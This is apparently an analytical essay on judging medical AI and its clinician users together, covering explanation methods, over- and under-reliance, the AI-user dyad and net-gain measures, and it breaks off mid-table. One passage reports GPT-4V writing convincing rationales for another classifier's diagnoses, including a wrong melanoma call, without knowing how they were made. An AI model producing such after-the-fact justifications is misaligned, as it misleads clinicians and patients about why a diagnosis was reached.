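# Measuring the reliability of medical AI and its user together: accuracy and robustness of decisions made with explanations

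## AI advice, explanation methods and the people who use them

Medical AI systems that help with diagnosis mostly give advice. A system takes in an image, a recording or a patient's data and returns a likely diagnosis, and a clinician or patient decides what to do about it. Many of the most accurate systems are neural networks, whose calculations are too large for any user to follow, so developers often add an explanation method, a procedure that shows the user why the AI gave a particular output. Developers hope that users who can see the reasons will accept good advice and reject bad advice.

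Suppose a dermatologist examines a pigmented spot on a patient's back and takes it for a nevus, a benign mole. The AI's output is "melanoma". She opens the heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that most influenced the output, and sees red over the lower left of the lesion. She looks there again, notices grey pigment she had missed, and decides to cut the lesion out. The output, the explanation and her final decision are all on record, but judging whether she decided correctly requires a reference standard, the best available answer against which to score a decision. Here, that will be the pathologist's report on the tissue.

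Any accuracy figure for early melanoma is uncertain because expert pathologists often disagree on the diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 lesions suspicious for melanoma. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For melanomas that had not yet become invasive, they were unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases.

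The dermatologist's second look also has a weakness, because the map shows her which area mattered to the output but not why. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. If she finds grey pigment in the red area, she will assume that the output was based on it. She may be wrong, because the same area might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that happened to appear with melanoma in the training images. If she finds nothing notable there, she learns nothing from the map. She has to fill the gap from her own knowledge, which makes confirmation bias more likely.

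### How the methods work

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the usual method for making a heat map. An image network processes a picture in layers, and the last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM works at this layer, as *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* describes for skin lesions. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "melanoma" would change with a small change in each grid (the gradient), uses the gradients to weight the grids, adds up the weighted grids and stretches the result over the photograph.

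Grad-CAM maps are blurry, and the cause of the blur is hard to identify. *Med-CAM* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with a new method on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, and reports that Grad-CAM maps leak into background skin, lighting artefacts and fine hair. The comparison is not neutral, because the paper promotes the new method. Some of the leak may also come from the classifier rather than from Grad-CAM. Chanda and colleagues found that the average Grad-CAM signal was 4.1 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it for an ordinary classifier, and 35.9 times as strong for a network trained with dermatologists' annotations. A blurry map can therefore result from an imprecise explanation method or from a classifier that uses the surrounding skin, and a dermatologist cannot tell which from one map.

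Feature attribution does a similar job for data that come as a list, such as age, body site and lesion diameter. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of melanoma without age or body site, 20% with age alone, 30% with site alone, and 50% with both. Age adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 15. Site adds 20 or 30, so its share is 25. The shares sum to the 40 points between the starting risk and the final one. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order, usually by approximation.

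*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 healthcare studies with users, 58 of which showed the importance of features in some form. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM in 7. *SMILE* (2026) mentions a skin lesion system that uses both, with Grad-CAM for the image and SHAP for the patient's data.

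LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case, then uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that the simple model may misrepresent the complicated one. She describes a project in which three networks classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or the approximations may have been inaccurate. A neurologist with only one of the three systems would not see that the explanations differed.

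Another explanation method retrieves similar cases, showing the user past images with known diagnoses. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a typical version in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Their network turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the system retrieves three training images with close embeddings, two with the patient's skin tone and one with the opposite tone. All three carry the label that the AI has just predicted. So when the AI wrongly outputs "melanoma", the user sees three real melanomas that look somewhat like the mole in question, and no similar-looking nevus that might make her doubt the prediction. The designer also decides what counts as similar. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) shows that developers can steer retrieval towards a chosen attribute, such as the area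 of the lesion.

Concept-based explanations are meant to close the interpretability gap by using the clinician's own vocabulary. For Chanda and colleagues' system, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with features from a fixed list, such as grey patterns, white lines and thick branched lines. The network predicts each feature separately, and the system reports a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The dermatologist sees the name and outline of each detected feature and can check every claim against the image, which a heat map does not allow. The method requires a lot of expert annotation, and a feature that the network detects by mistake still reads like a finding.

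Written rationales from language models are the newest kind of explanation and the easiest to misread. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the researchers' own classifier made the diagnosis. They then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, to explain that diagnosis. GPT-4V had not helped make the diagnosis and wrote its explanation without using the classifier's calculations. Such a rationale gives reasons that could support a diagnosis, regardless of how the diagnosis was made. When the classifier mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other.

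A developer can tie an explanation's text more closely to the model it explains. *XMorph* (2026), a system for brain tumours, gives its language model the predicted class, the confidence and the features with the largest SHAP values, so the text starts from the classifier's attributions. Even so, factual wording is a weak guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated the reasoning of several models. Two of them, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, often scored near the maximum for factuality whether or not the diagnosis was right.

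### Confidence scores

Many systems also give advice about certainty by showing a number, such as "melanoma, 90%". If the number is accurate, users can judge from it how much weight the output deserves, but it doesn't explain the output. *Computer Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma Using Deep Neural Networks and Game Theory* reports both probabilities and an explanation for one misleading lesion. The system first gave melanoma a probability of 0.53 and benign keratosis, a harmless growth, 0.46, so it could barely separate the two. A second stage, trained specifically to distinguish them, raised melanoma to 0.90, and its heat map centred on a small whitish area that matters for the diagnosis. The lesion was a melanoma. A dermatologist could have acted on the rise from 0.53 to 0.90 without looking at the heat map.

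A study therefore has to vary the two separately to show which one influenced the user. Sources disagree on whether a confidence rating counts as an explanation. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, list confidence ratings among the forms of explanation. Xu and colleagues count prediction plus confidence as the most basic of their four explanation conditions, while Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the MIT News account of the same research, describes that condition as having no explanation. Zewe's description is better because it makes the condition a proper baseline, so any difference between it and the heat map group is due to the heat map.

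### Properties of an explanation and its usefulness

Lago and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, though their article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's policy. They propose evaluating an explanation method on four criteria, in a fixed order.

The first criterion, consistency, is whether similar inputs give similar explanations. To test it, the evaluator rotates the image slightly or adds noise and measures how much the heat map changes. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what an expert would point to. A common measure is the area shared by the heat map and the expert's outline, divided by the total area they cover together. Fidelity is how well the explanation matches what the model actually does. One test is to scramble the model's learned parameters. If the explanation stays the same, it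 cannot have depended on them. The last criterion, usefulness, is whether the explanation helps a person do the task better or faster. Testing this requires a study with medical professionals.

The team tested the first three criteria on two heat map methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Changes in X-ray dose and rotation altered the heat maps noticeably even where the model's accuracy held steady. Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The article sets no pass marks and does not test usefulness.

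An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map over that text would correctly show what the classifier used, but a clinician would find it implausible. In their order of testing, this would count against the explanation method before any clinician saw it. That seems doubtful, because a dermatologist who finds the red area on a pen mark learns that she should discount the output. Plausibility also depends on who judges it. Chanda and colleagues measured how much pairs of clinicians overlapped in the features they chose for the same lesion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.28. The overlap between clinicians and the AI was 0.27.

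An explanation can also be faithful and plausible and still not help the dermatologist decide. Fidelity measures how well the explanation matches the model, but she has to judge the lesion. She needs the explanation to look visibly different when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If the map highlights the darkest part of the lesion in both cases, it can describe the model accurately without helping her decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

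Chanda and colleagues' experiment fits this account. To check fidelity, they scrambled the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the output score changed. They concluded that their explanations were faithful. In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: alone, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and nevi diagnosed correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% and then to 73.2%. The second increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). Yet from the second phase to the third, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%. These increases are hard to attribute to the explanations because the third phase also introduced the AI's confidence score.

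Users' opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how it affects their decisions. Wagner and Schlippe's *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave a box around the finding together with a written report the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses. Much of the field also relies on opinions from small groups. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) uses questionnaires from three dermatologists, and in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, about half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

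### Advice taken and advice refused

Measuring how an explanation affects decisions requires sorting them by whether the AI was right and whether the user followed its advice.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Error avoided, if the user's own answer is right |

The condition in the last cell matters when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one. "Follows" is also ambiguous, because a dermatologist who agrees with the AI's diagnosis of "melanoma" may have reached it without relying on the AI. Telling agreement from reliance requires knowing what she thought before she saw the advice.

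*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports a study in which twelve dermatologists each classified 100 images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In about one case in ten, the dermatologist had been right and the AI was wrong. In 39% of those cases the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer, which is a clear case of over-reliance. Mean accuracy still rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, so users can over-rely on an AI and still be more accurate with it, as long as the AI is right often enough.

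Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which emergency dispatchers under-relied on an AI. The AI analysed live calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified one as a cardiac arrest. In earlier tests on recorded calls, it had recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. In the trial, dispatchers with the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers without them. Hildt thinks the lack of explanations with the alerts may have contributed, along with poor training and a fairly high number of false alarms. No study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

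An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI would have helped in Copenhagen, but it would have done harm in the cases where the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the explanation phase raised agreement with the AI by 2.4 percentage points overall. Where the AI was wrong, agreement went from 63.0% to 67.9%. This difference is too uncertain to count as established, but it does not suggest that the clinicians had become more selective about when to agree. Patients need that selectiveness from the doctor and the AI together, the unit that Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi named the AI-user dyad in 2022. Does an explanation make this pair's decisions more reliable?

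## The proposal to judge the AI and its user together

The idea of the AI-user dyad comes from an argument about trust. Articles on medical AI often claim that explanations foster trust in it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi ask what this claim would have to mean for that trust to be justified. They conclude that the claim is implausible for a physician trusting an AI, but more plausible for a patient trusting the physician and the AI together.

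### Accepting an output that nobody can follow

The argument starts from computational reliabilism, the view that one may accept the output of a computational process if the process is reliable, even if its inner workings are opaque. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medicine. For example, an oncologist who can't follow how a program calculates chemotherapy doses may still accept a dose if the program nearly always gets doses right. She needs evidence of that, known in the theory as reliability indicators. The original list had four: tests against known solutions and experimental data, robustness analysis (checking that a result doesn't depend on some arbitrary simplification in the model), a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

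The oncologist can have all of this without an explanation of any single dose. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that an explanation would help her much. In a passage quoted in Theunissen and Browning's *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), they object that the program producing the explanation is opaque too, so someone unsure whether to believe the AI must also decide whether to believe the heat map. Ferrario and Loi point out that Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about transparency, calling it not always necessary in one place and necessary but not sufficient in another. Ferrario and Loi prefer the claim that it isn't necessary, as long as the claim is about the AI alone.

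### Trust as reliance with little monitoring

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something while doing little to check it, so the less a physician monitors the AI, the more she trusts it. Monitoring covers anything she does to check an output, such as discussing it with a colleague or looking into the quality of the data.

Low monitoring is not enough to make trust appropriate, because people can check too little for bad reasons. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who has used a system many times, has learnt where it goes wrong and no longer checks most of its outputs. They contrast him with an enthusiast who checks just as little because the interface is easy to use and his colleagues like it. The experienced physician's belief in the AI is justified because it has good grounds. Ferrario and Loi also call it warranted, a term they borrow from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, because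 the AI's reliability causes his belief and his belief causes him to check less. If the AI were unreliable, he would not believe in it. A physician who has read good test results but has no say in whether she supervises the AI does not have warranted trust, because her belief does not cause her lack of checking.

Explanations therefore foster trust in an AI if and only if they help justify the belief that it is reliable and, through that belief, lead the user to check the AI less.

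Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that AI systems can be reliable and that people can rely on them, but cannot trust them. Ferrario and Loi use "trust" in a thinner sense, without the moral expectations that people have of each other, so part of this disagreement is about the meaning of the word. The disagreement also matters less for a dyad, because it includes a person whom the patient can trust in the fuller sense. On either view, whether the dyad gets diagnoses right is a separate question.

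### Why explanations don't make the AI itself more reliable

Adding a heat map to an AI that misses one melanoma in ten doesn't change how many it misses. The evidence for its reliability comes from testing it on cases with known answers, which requires no explanations. Developers may use heat maps to find and fix a fault, such as a network relying on pen marks. But they still have to test the improved network, and the test result then justifies the belief that it is reliable. Ferrario and Loi therefore call the contribution of explanations to this belief indirect and inessential.

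Using explanations to check an AI also conflicts with the other half of the definition, that trust means monitoring less. A dermatologist who opens a heat map to see whether an output makes sense is monitoring the AI more than a colleague who just accepts the output, so by that definition her use of the heat map can't be an instance of trust.

A physician might see that an AI comes with explanations, feel reassured and stop checking. Ferrario and Loi accept that this may happen and deny only that the explanations justify it. The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study came to trust the AI more without becoming significantly more accurate. They may be an example, if the explanations caused the increase in trust.

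### Moving the user to the other side

In most clinics the physician, not the AI, makes the decision. A patient whose physician has consulted an AI cares whether the resulting diagnosis is right. Ferrario and Loi therefore change the account of trust so that the patient, or the public in general, trusts the physician and the AI together.

When the AI and the physician are judged together, the physician's checking counts in favour of trust. Even a very reliable AI makes some mistakes, and a physician who understands it better may be more likely to doubt it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. If she corrects some of its errors, the pair becomes more reliable even though the AI has not changed.

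Ferrario and Loi describe an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a lesion is cancer. He is inclined to ignore the AI, but he knows that it is on average more accurate than physicians with his experience. He opens a heat map and finds that the marked pixels lie far from the lesion. Since skin that far away is very unlikely to be relevant to the diagnosis, he goes with his own judgement.

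This also explains what Ferrario and Loi call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI fully. There is no contradiction, because the public trusts the physician and the AI as a pair, while the physician trusts the AI alone. Patients don't need to check the pair much because the physician checks the AI a lot, much as passengers can sleep on a plane because the pilots monitor the autopilot. But the physician's doubts need to fall mostly on the AI's errors, since a physician who rejects everything the AI suggests is working unaided, and one who accepts everything adds nothing to it.

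### What Ferrario and Loi propose to measure

Ferrario and Loi suggest measuring the dyad's reliability as the "accuracy, robustness, etc. of decisions resulting from the use of explainability methods". This is a good start, but it leaves whoever runs the study a lot to decide. Accuracy is fairly clear once there is a reference standard, but they never define robustness. They list it alongside "accurate" and "precise", both for the AI alone and for the dyad. For an image classifier, it might mean that the output stays the same when someone rotates the photograph. A dyad can also change because a different dermatologist is on duty, because she is tired, or because the manufacturer has updated the software. Robustness analysis in computational reliabilism differs again, because it tests a model's assumptions.

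The wording is also a problem because the accuracy of decisions made with explanations doesn't show what the explanations contributed unless a baseline group sees the same AI output without them.

Ferrario and Loi raise this comparison as one of several questions about dyads that need different studies. They ask whether dyads are more reliable on average when the AI is explainable to the user. An experiment can answer that with many physicians and a modest number of cases each. They also ask whether one dyad is more reliable than another, such as Dr Weber with the AI compared with Dr Rossi with the same AI, and which features of the users make the difference. Answering that requires many cases with known answers for each physician. Answering one question may not help answer the other, because explanations could improve average reliability while making Dr Rossi's decisions less reliable.

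Whether reliable dyads cause public trust is a separate question, which researchers have to answer by studying patients. Patients might trust a reliable dyad because of the hospital's brand, and would then trust an unreliable one at the same hospital just as much. Ferrario and Loi suggest that if this is common, society might need new institutions to audit dyads. They are unsure how well audits would fit with high public trust, since auditing is a form of monitoring.

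They offer no data on any of this. They describe their case for the dyad as a sketch based on a priori considerations and call for empirical research to test it.

### Can physicians catch the errors?

The argument depends on physicians being able to use explanations to tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs. Suppose the dermatologist and the AI disagree about 30 lesions, and the AI is right about 20 of them. If he always accepts the AI's answer, the pair gets 20 right.

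Now suppose he rejects the AI's output whenever the marked pixels lie off the lesion. If this happens in 6 of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong and 2 of the 20 where it is right, he corrects 6 errors and introduces 2, so the pair gets 24 of the 30 cases right. But suppose the pixels lie off the lesion in 40% of cases whether or not the AI is right, perhaps because the explanation method is imprecise. He then corrects 4 errors and introduces 8, so the pair gets 16 right. His reasoning about each lesion sounds equally sensible in both scenarios, so we can't tell from one example of an error he caught which scenario is closer to reality.

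The story is also favourable because the dermatologist looks at the explanation when he already disagrees with the AI, and the explanation then supports his view. When he and the AI make the same mistake, he doesn't have that reason to look.

According to Ferrario and Loi, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado doubts that physicians can detect an AI's errors, and he holds that reliability depends on understanding the nature, distribution and source of errors. The full title of *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (Alvarado, 2022) refers to pigeons, which people can quickly train to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. Alvarado doesn't think this ability, in pigeons or in an algorithm, is a reason to get rid of radiologists. In the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, he says people assume that opaque systems know better than other sources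 because the systems do mathematics. A physician who assumes this may not even try to find an AI's errors.

Ferrario and Loi reply to Alvarado that explanations could be key to the reliability of the physician and AI together if, and to the extent that, they improve physicians' ability to detect errors. This is a fair reply, but it means that whether explanations help is an empirical question, which experiments with deliberately biased models have since tested.

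### Validation or reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions. On the Validation View, a clinician may use an AI's output if the AI has passed the kind of testing that drugs and devices go through. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if an explanation lets her understand why the AI produced it.

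Supporters of validation often point out that doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without anyone knowing how they work, because trials showed that the drugs were effective. The philosopher Alex London, whom Theunissen and Browning quote, warns that patients suffer when people value explanations of how a treatment works above careful testing of its practical merits.

The analogy is a good one, but it seems to me a better argument for testing dyads than for testing AIs.

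The usual test of a diagnostic AI measures how often its output matches the reference standard, with no clinician involved. Unlike a drug trial, it doesn't measure what happens to patients. A system can do well on this test and still work poorly in clinics, as Theunissen and Browning describe in the case of Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs, but many photographs taken in real clinics were dark, blurred or off-centre. It did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

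Theunissen and Browning think that accuracy scores and heat maps are not enough here, and that clinicians need an "institutional explanation", an account of who built the system, for which patients and with what priorities, how they tested it, and how they will keep it accurate. A dermatologist who knows that a melanoma system learnt mostly from light-skinned patients has a reason to doubt its results on dark skin, even without a heat map. So even if Ferrario and Loi are right that better understanding helps users catch errors, that understanding need not come from explanations of single outputs.

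Holm defends the Explanation View. He answers the objection that explanation methods only approximate the AI by noting that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it still explains how gases behave. He also argues that explanations matter in shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient deliberate together. He borrows the case of an AI that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and "the system is very accurate" is a poor answer. Holm claims only that clinicians seem to need explanations for decisions of this kind, not that they always need them.

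The clinician could perhaps answer from the medical literature, comparing survival and side effects, without knowing how the AI ranked the options. But even if Holm is right, his argument concerns what a patient needs in order to choose. It would still hold if explanations did not change accuracy, so it gives no reason to expect the clinician and AI together to be more reliable.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, come closer to Ferrario and Loi's claim. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the AI recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With an opaque AI, she would have to overrule a system more accurate than she is or defer to it without knowing what was wrong with her own judgement. Lim and colleagues also expect doctors who engage with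 the AI's reasons to learn from them and keep up their skills. If they are right, explanations might matter more for a dyad's reliability over several years than in a single-session experiment.

They present this as a reason to favour explanations, but one that other considerations can outweigh, such as the greater accuracy of an opaque model. They also limit it to explanations that closely match how the AI works, and accept that the most accurate models may have no such explanations. Rationales like those GPT-4V wrote for Xu and colleagues' classifier would not qualify. Lim and colleagues compare a language model that justifies another model's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does.

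An explanation can be faithful but useless. The proposal discusses an example from other researchers in which an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, and the explanation is that it gave a lot of weight to the patient's fondness for badminton. The proposal's answer is that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. It gives much the same answer to an experiment in which explanations failed to help clinicians. This may be good advice, but it makes the claim hard to test, because one can always blame a failure on the design or the training.

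### Explainability as a proxy for reliability

The weakest part of Ferrario and Loi's case is their argument that explainability is a meaningful proxy for the reliability of a physician-AI dyad. They reason that developers can test an AI on large amounts of data, but nobody can yet do this for an individual physician working with an AI, because such data are harder to produce. Patients would be unlikely to see the data anyway, since a physician with bad results would face stigma.

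The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of data. A proxy is useful only if it correlates with what it stands for, so dyads with explanations would have to be more reliable than dyads without them. Ferrario and Loi say researchers still need to find out whether they are. Until then, the only support for the proxy is the a priori argument that explanations may help users catch errors, and the example of the 30 lesions shows that explanations may also make errors harder to catch.

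The argument can be repaired with experiments that compare groups of physicians with and without explanations, though data on individual physicians may be scarce. If the physicians with explanations did clearly better, a patient who knew nothing about her own dermatologist could reasonably be somewhat reassured that his AI provides them. But she should be only slightly reassured if individual dermatologists differed from each other much more than the two groups did.

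The proxy is also hard to reconcile with Ferrario and Loi's standards. They say it is unjustified to treat an explainable AI tested on limited data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more cases. The same should apply to dyads. They also want trust to depend on actual reliability, but a patient who trusts a dyad because the software has heat maps will trust it just as much if the physician never opens them.

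### Judging the interaction

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Ferrario returns to the subject with Facchini and Durán, one of the founders of computational reliabilism. They make little use of trust, which they regard as a contested idea. They ask when a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing that the output of a person and an AI is good enough for its purpose. They answer that a reliable interaction must have produced it.

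In this proposal, an interaction is a repeatable process. The task, the AI and the interaction protocol (the fixed rules for when and how the user sees the AI's advice and records a decision) stay the same, while the cases change. One dermatologist's diagnosis of one mole is a single run of this process. The process is reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases for which people use it, and reliability comes in degrees. An AI that is unreliable by itself can still be part of a reliable interaction, for example if the protocol sends doubtful cases to a second reviewer.

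The users may also change, as long as they are qualified, so Dr Weber and Dr Rossi can run the same process with very different results. A patient of Dr Rossi's who learns that the process is reliable has learnt something about qualified dermatologists in general. Ferrario and colleagues' account is therefore better suited to comparing protocols than to comparing individual dyads, although comparing dyads was one of the aims in 2022.

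The proposal sorts the evidence for reliability into three families of indicators. The first covers performance: how often the pair is right, whether users override the AI at the right times, and whether the results hold up for different groups of patients. The second covers scientific standards, such as whether the AI predicts the right thing, whether anyone has tested the process under the conditions of its intended use, and whether there is a rule for when not to use it. The third covers institutions. A clinic that trains its dermatologists, reviews their disagreements with the AI and tells them about software updates gives patients more reason to accept a diagnosis than one that only installs the same software.

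Ferrario and colleagues partly fill the gap around robustness. They want gains to be stable over time, after updates, and when the mix of cases shifts in foreseeable ways, but they don't say how stable the gains must be.

It also gives them a better answer to Alvarado, who renewed his criticism of computational reliabilism in 2026, partly on the grounds that failures are hard to diagnose from outside an opaque system. They reply that the indicators should include monitoring, referral of difficult cases and control of updates. A physician may be unable to see that the AI is wrong about a particular patient, but an audit of several hundred patients against biopsy results can show that it keeps missing one kind of melanoma. The audit comes too late to help the patients it covers, and it works only where the correct diagnosis is eventually known.

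Complementarity is a performance measure that is met when the pair makes fewer errors than either the user or the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat it as evidence of reliability but don't define reliability by it. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could make fewer errors, yet a physician who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. A pair can also be complementary and still make too many errors for anyone to rely on it, as when a dermatologist gets 45 lesions in 100 wrong, the AI gets 40 wrong and together they get 35 wrong.

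Explanations play a much smaller part in this account than they did in 2022. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which complementarity was negative on average for prediction tasks, and they note that explanations and confidence displays do not reliably produce complementarity. They advise designers to rely more on clear procedures for disagreement and second review. They now treat access to an AI's inner workings as one contributor among many, and often an optional one. They also want developers to complete a 14-item checklist before deployment. None of the items is about explanations, although the item on the protocol could include them.

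| Item | Family | Minimum to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Standards, institutions | Which cases the AI is for, and when to abstain or refer |
| Interaction protocol | Performance, institutions | How users consult the AI and handle disagreement |
| User competence | Institutions | Who may use it, and with what training |
| Performance | Performance | Errors of the user, the AI and the pair |
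| Complementarity | Performance | Whether it occurs, its size and its stability |
| Interaction cost | Institutions | Time or money spent, and the method of estimating it |
| Efficiency | Performance, institutions | Net gain, the threshold and the reasons for it |
| Uncertainty | Performance, standards | When an uncertain output triggers human review |
| Validity | Standards | Why the target, labels and inputs suit the decision |
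| Updates | Institutions | Versions, triggers for retesting, notices to users |
| Monitoring | Institutions | Tracking, incident reports and responsibility |
| Subgroups | Performance | Errors in each relevant group of patients |
| Fairness of the target | Standards | The fairness criterion and the case for it |
| Fairness audits | Institutions | How often they happen, and who acts on the results |

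### Gains and what they cost

A pair can also achieve complementarity but gain too little to justify the extra work. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic examiner, Clarice, who compares voices on recordings with the help of a speaker recognition tool. She and the tool usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Since she has to spend time on every extra round and document it for the court, the lab is better off forgoing that small improvement.

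To weigh the two sides, they start from the gross gain, Δ, which is the number of errors made by the better of the two alone minus the number made by the pair. They then subtract the cost of the interaction, *c*, multiplied by a threshold, λ:

net gain = Δ − λ*c*

The threshold is the smallest improvement that an institution requires for each unit of cost, and it expresses cost in terms of errors. Complementarity counts as efficient when the net gain is above zero.

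Suppose that, out of 100 lesions, a dermatologist alone gets 20 wrong, the AI alone gets 15 wrong and the pair gets 12 wrong. The gross gain is 3 fewer errors than the AI alone. If consulting the AI takes two extra minutes per lesion, it adds 200 minutes in total. A hospital that wants at least one error avoided for every 60 extra minutes would need 3.3 fewer errors, so the net gain is −0.3 and the consultations are inefficient. A hospital that accepts one error avoided for every 90 minutes would need only 2.2 fewer errors, so the net gain is 0.8.

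The same dyad can therefore pass in one hospital and fail in another, and Ferrario and colleagues accept this. They suggest that institutions take λ from an existing policy, adapt it from the thresholds that health economists use to decide whether a treatment is worth its price, or set it in consultation with experts and the people affected. In each case, the institution should publish the value and the reasons for it, because a claim of efficiency means little without them.

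Ferrario and colleagues define net gain only for pairs that achieve complementarity. If the AI in the example got 11 lesions wrong instead of 15, the pair, with 12 errors, would no longer beat it, and there would be no net gain to calculate. Yet the pair would still make 8 fewer errors than the dermatologist alone. In a clinic where a dermatologist will make the decision in any case, the comparison with the dermatologist alone is the one that matters to patients, and the clinic would have to work out separately whether avoiding 8 errors is worth 200 minutes.

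To make both comparisons, the clinic has to record the dermatologist's own diagnosis, the AI's output and the final decision for every lesion, along with the protocol she followed.

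## Calculating the accuracy and robustness of a dyad's decisions

Once the clinic has these records and a reference standard, it can calculate the dyad's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the percentage of melanomas that the dermatologist finally diagnoses as melanoma after seeing the AI's output. Specificity is the percentage of benign lesions that she finally diagnoses as benign after seeing it.

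Suppose a doctor using the AI classifies 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. She correctly classifies 80 of the melanomas and 810 of the 900 benign lesions, so her sensitivity is 80%, her specificity is 90% and her plain accuracy is 89%. A colleague who called every lesion benign would have a plain accuracy of 90% but would miss every melanoma. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks them correctly, at 85% for her and 50% for him.

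Balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on how common melanoma is. If she moves to a clinic where half of the lesions are melanomas, her plain accuracy drops from 89% to 85% even if she recognises each kind of lesion as well as before. But the melanomas there may be at a different stage and easier or harder to recognise, which would also change her sensitivity.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

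None of these figures shows how the dermatologist copes with the AI's mistakes. For that, the clinic needs conditional accuracy, which means scoring her final decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Call the AI's own accuracy p, the dyad's accuracy when the AI is right a₁, and the dyad's accuracy when the AI is wrong a₀. The dyad's overall accuracy is then

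A(p) = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In one experiment, online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, helped by an AI that was right on 84% of them. Workers who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Workers who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. The explanations raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed.

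An invented example shows how two such effects can nearly cancel out. The AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. Unaided users are right in 620 of those 850 and in 80 of the other 150. For simplicity, users in this example never abandon a right answer that the AI shares, and never find the right answer when they and the AI both start with a wrong one.

| AI's output and user's first answer | Cases | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
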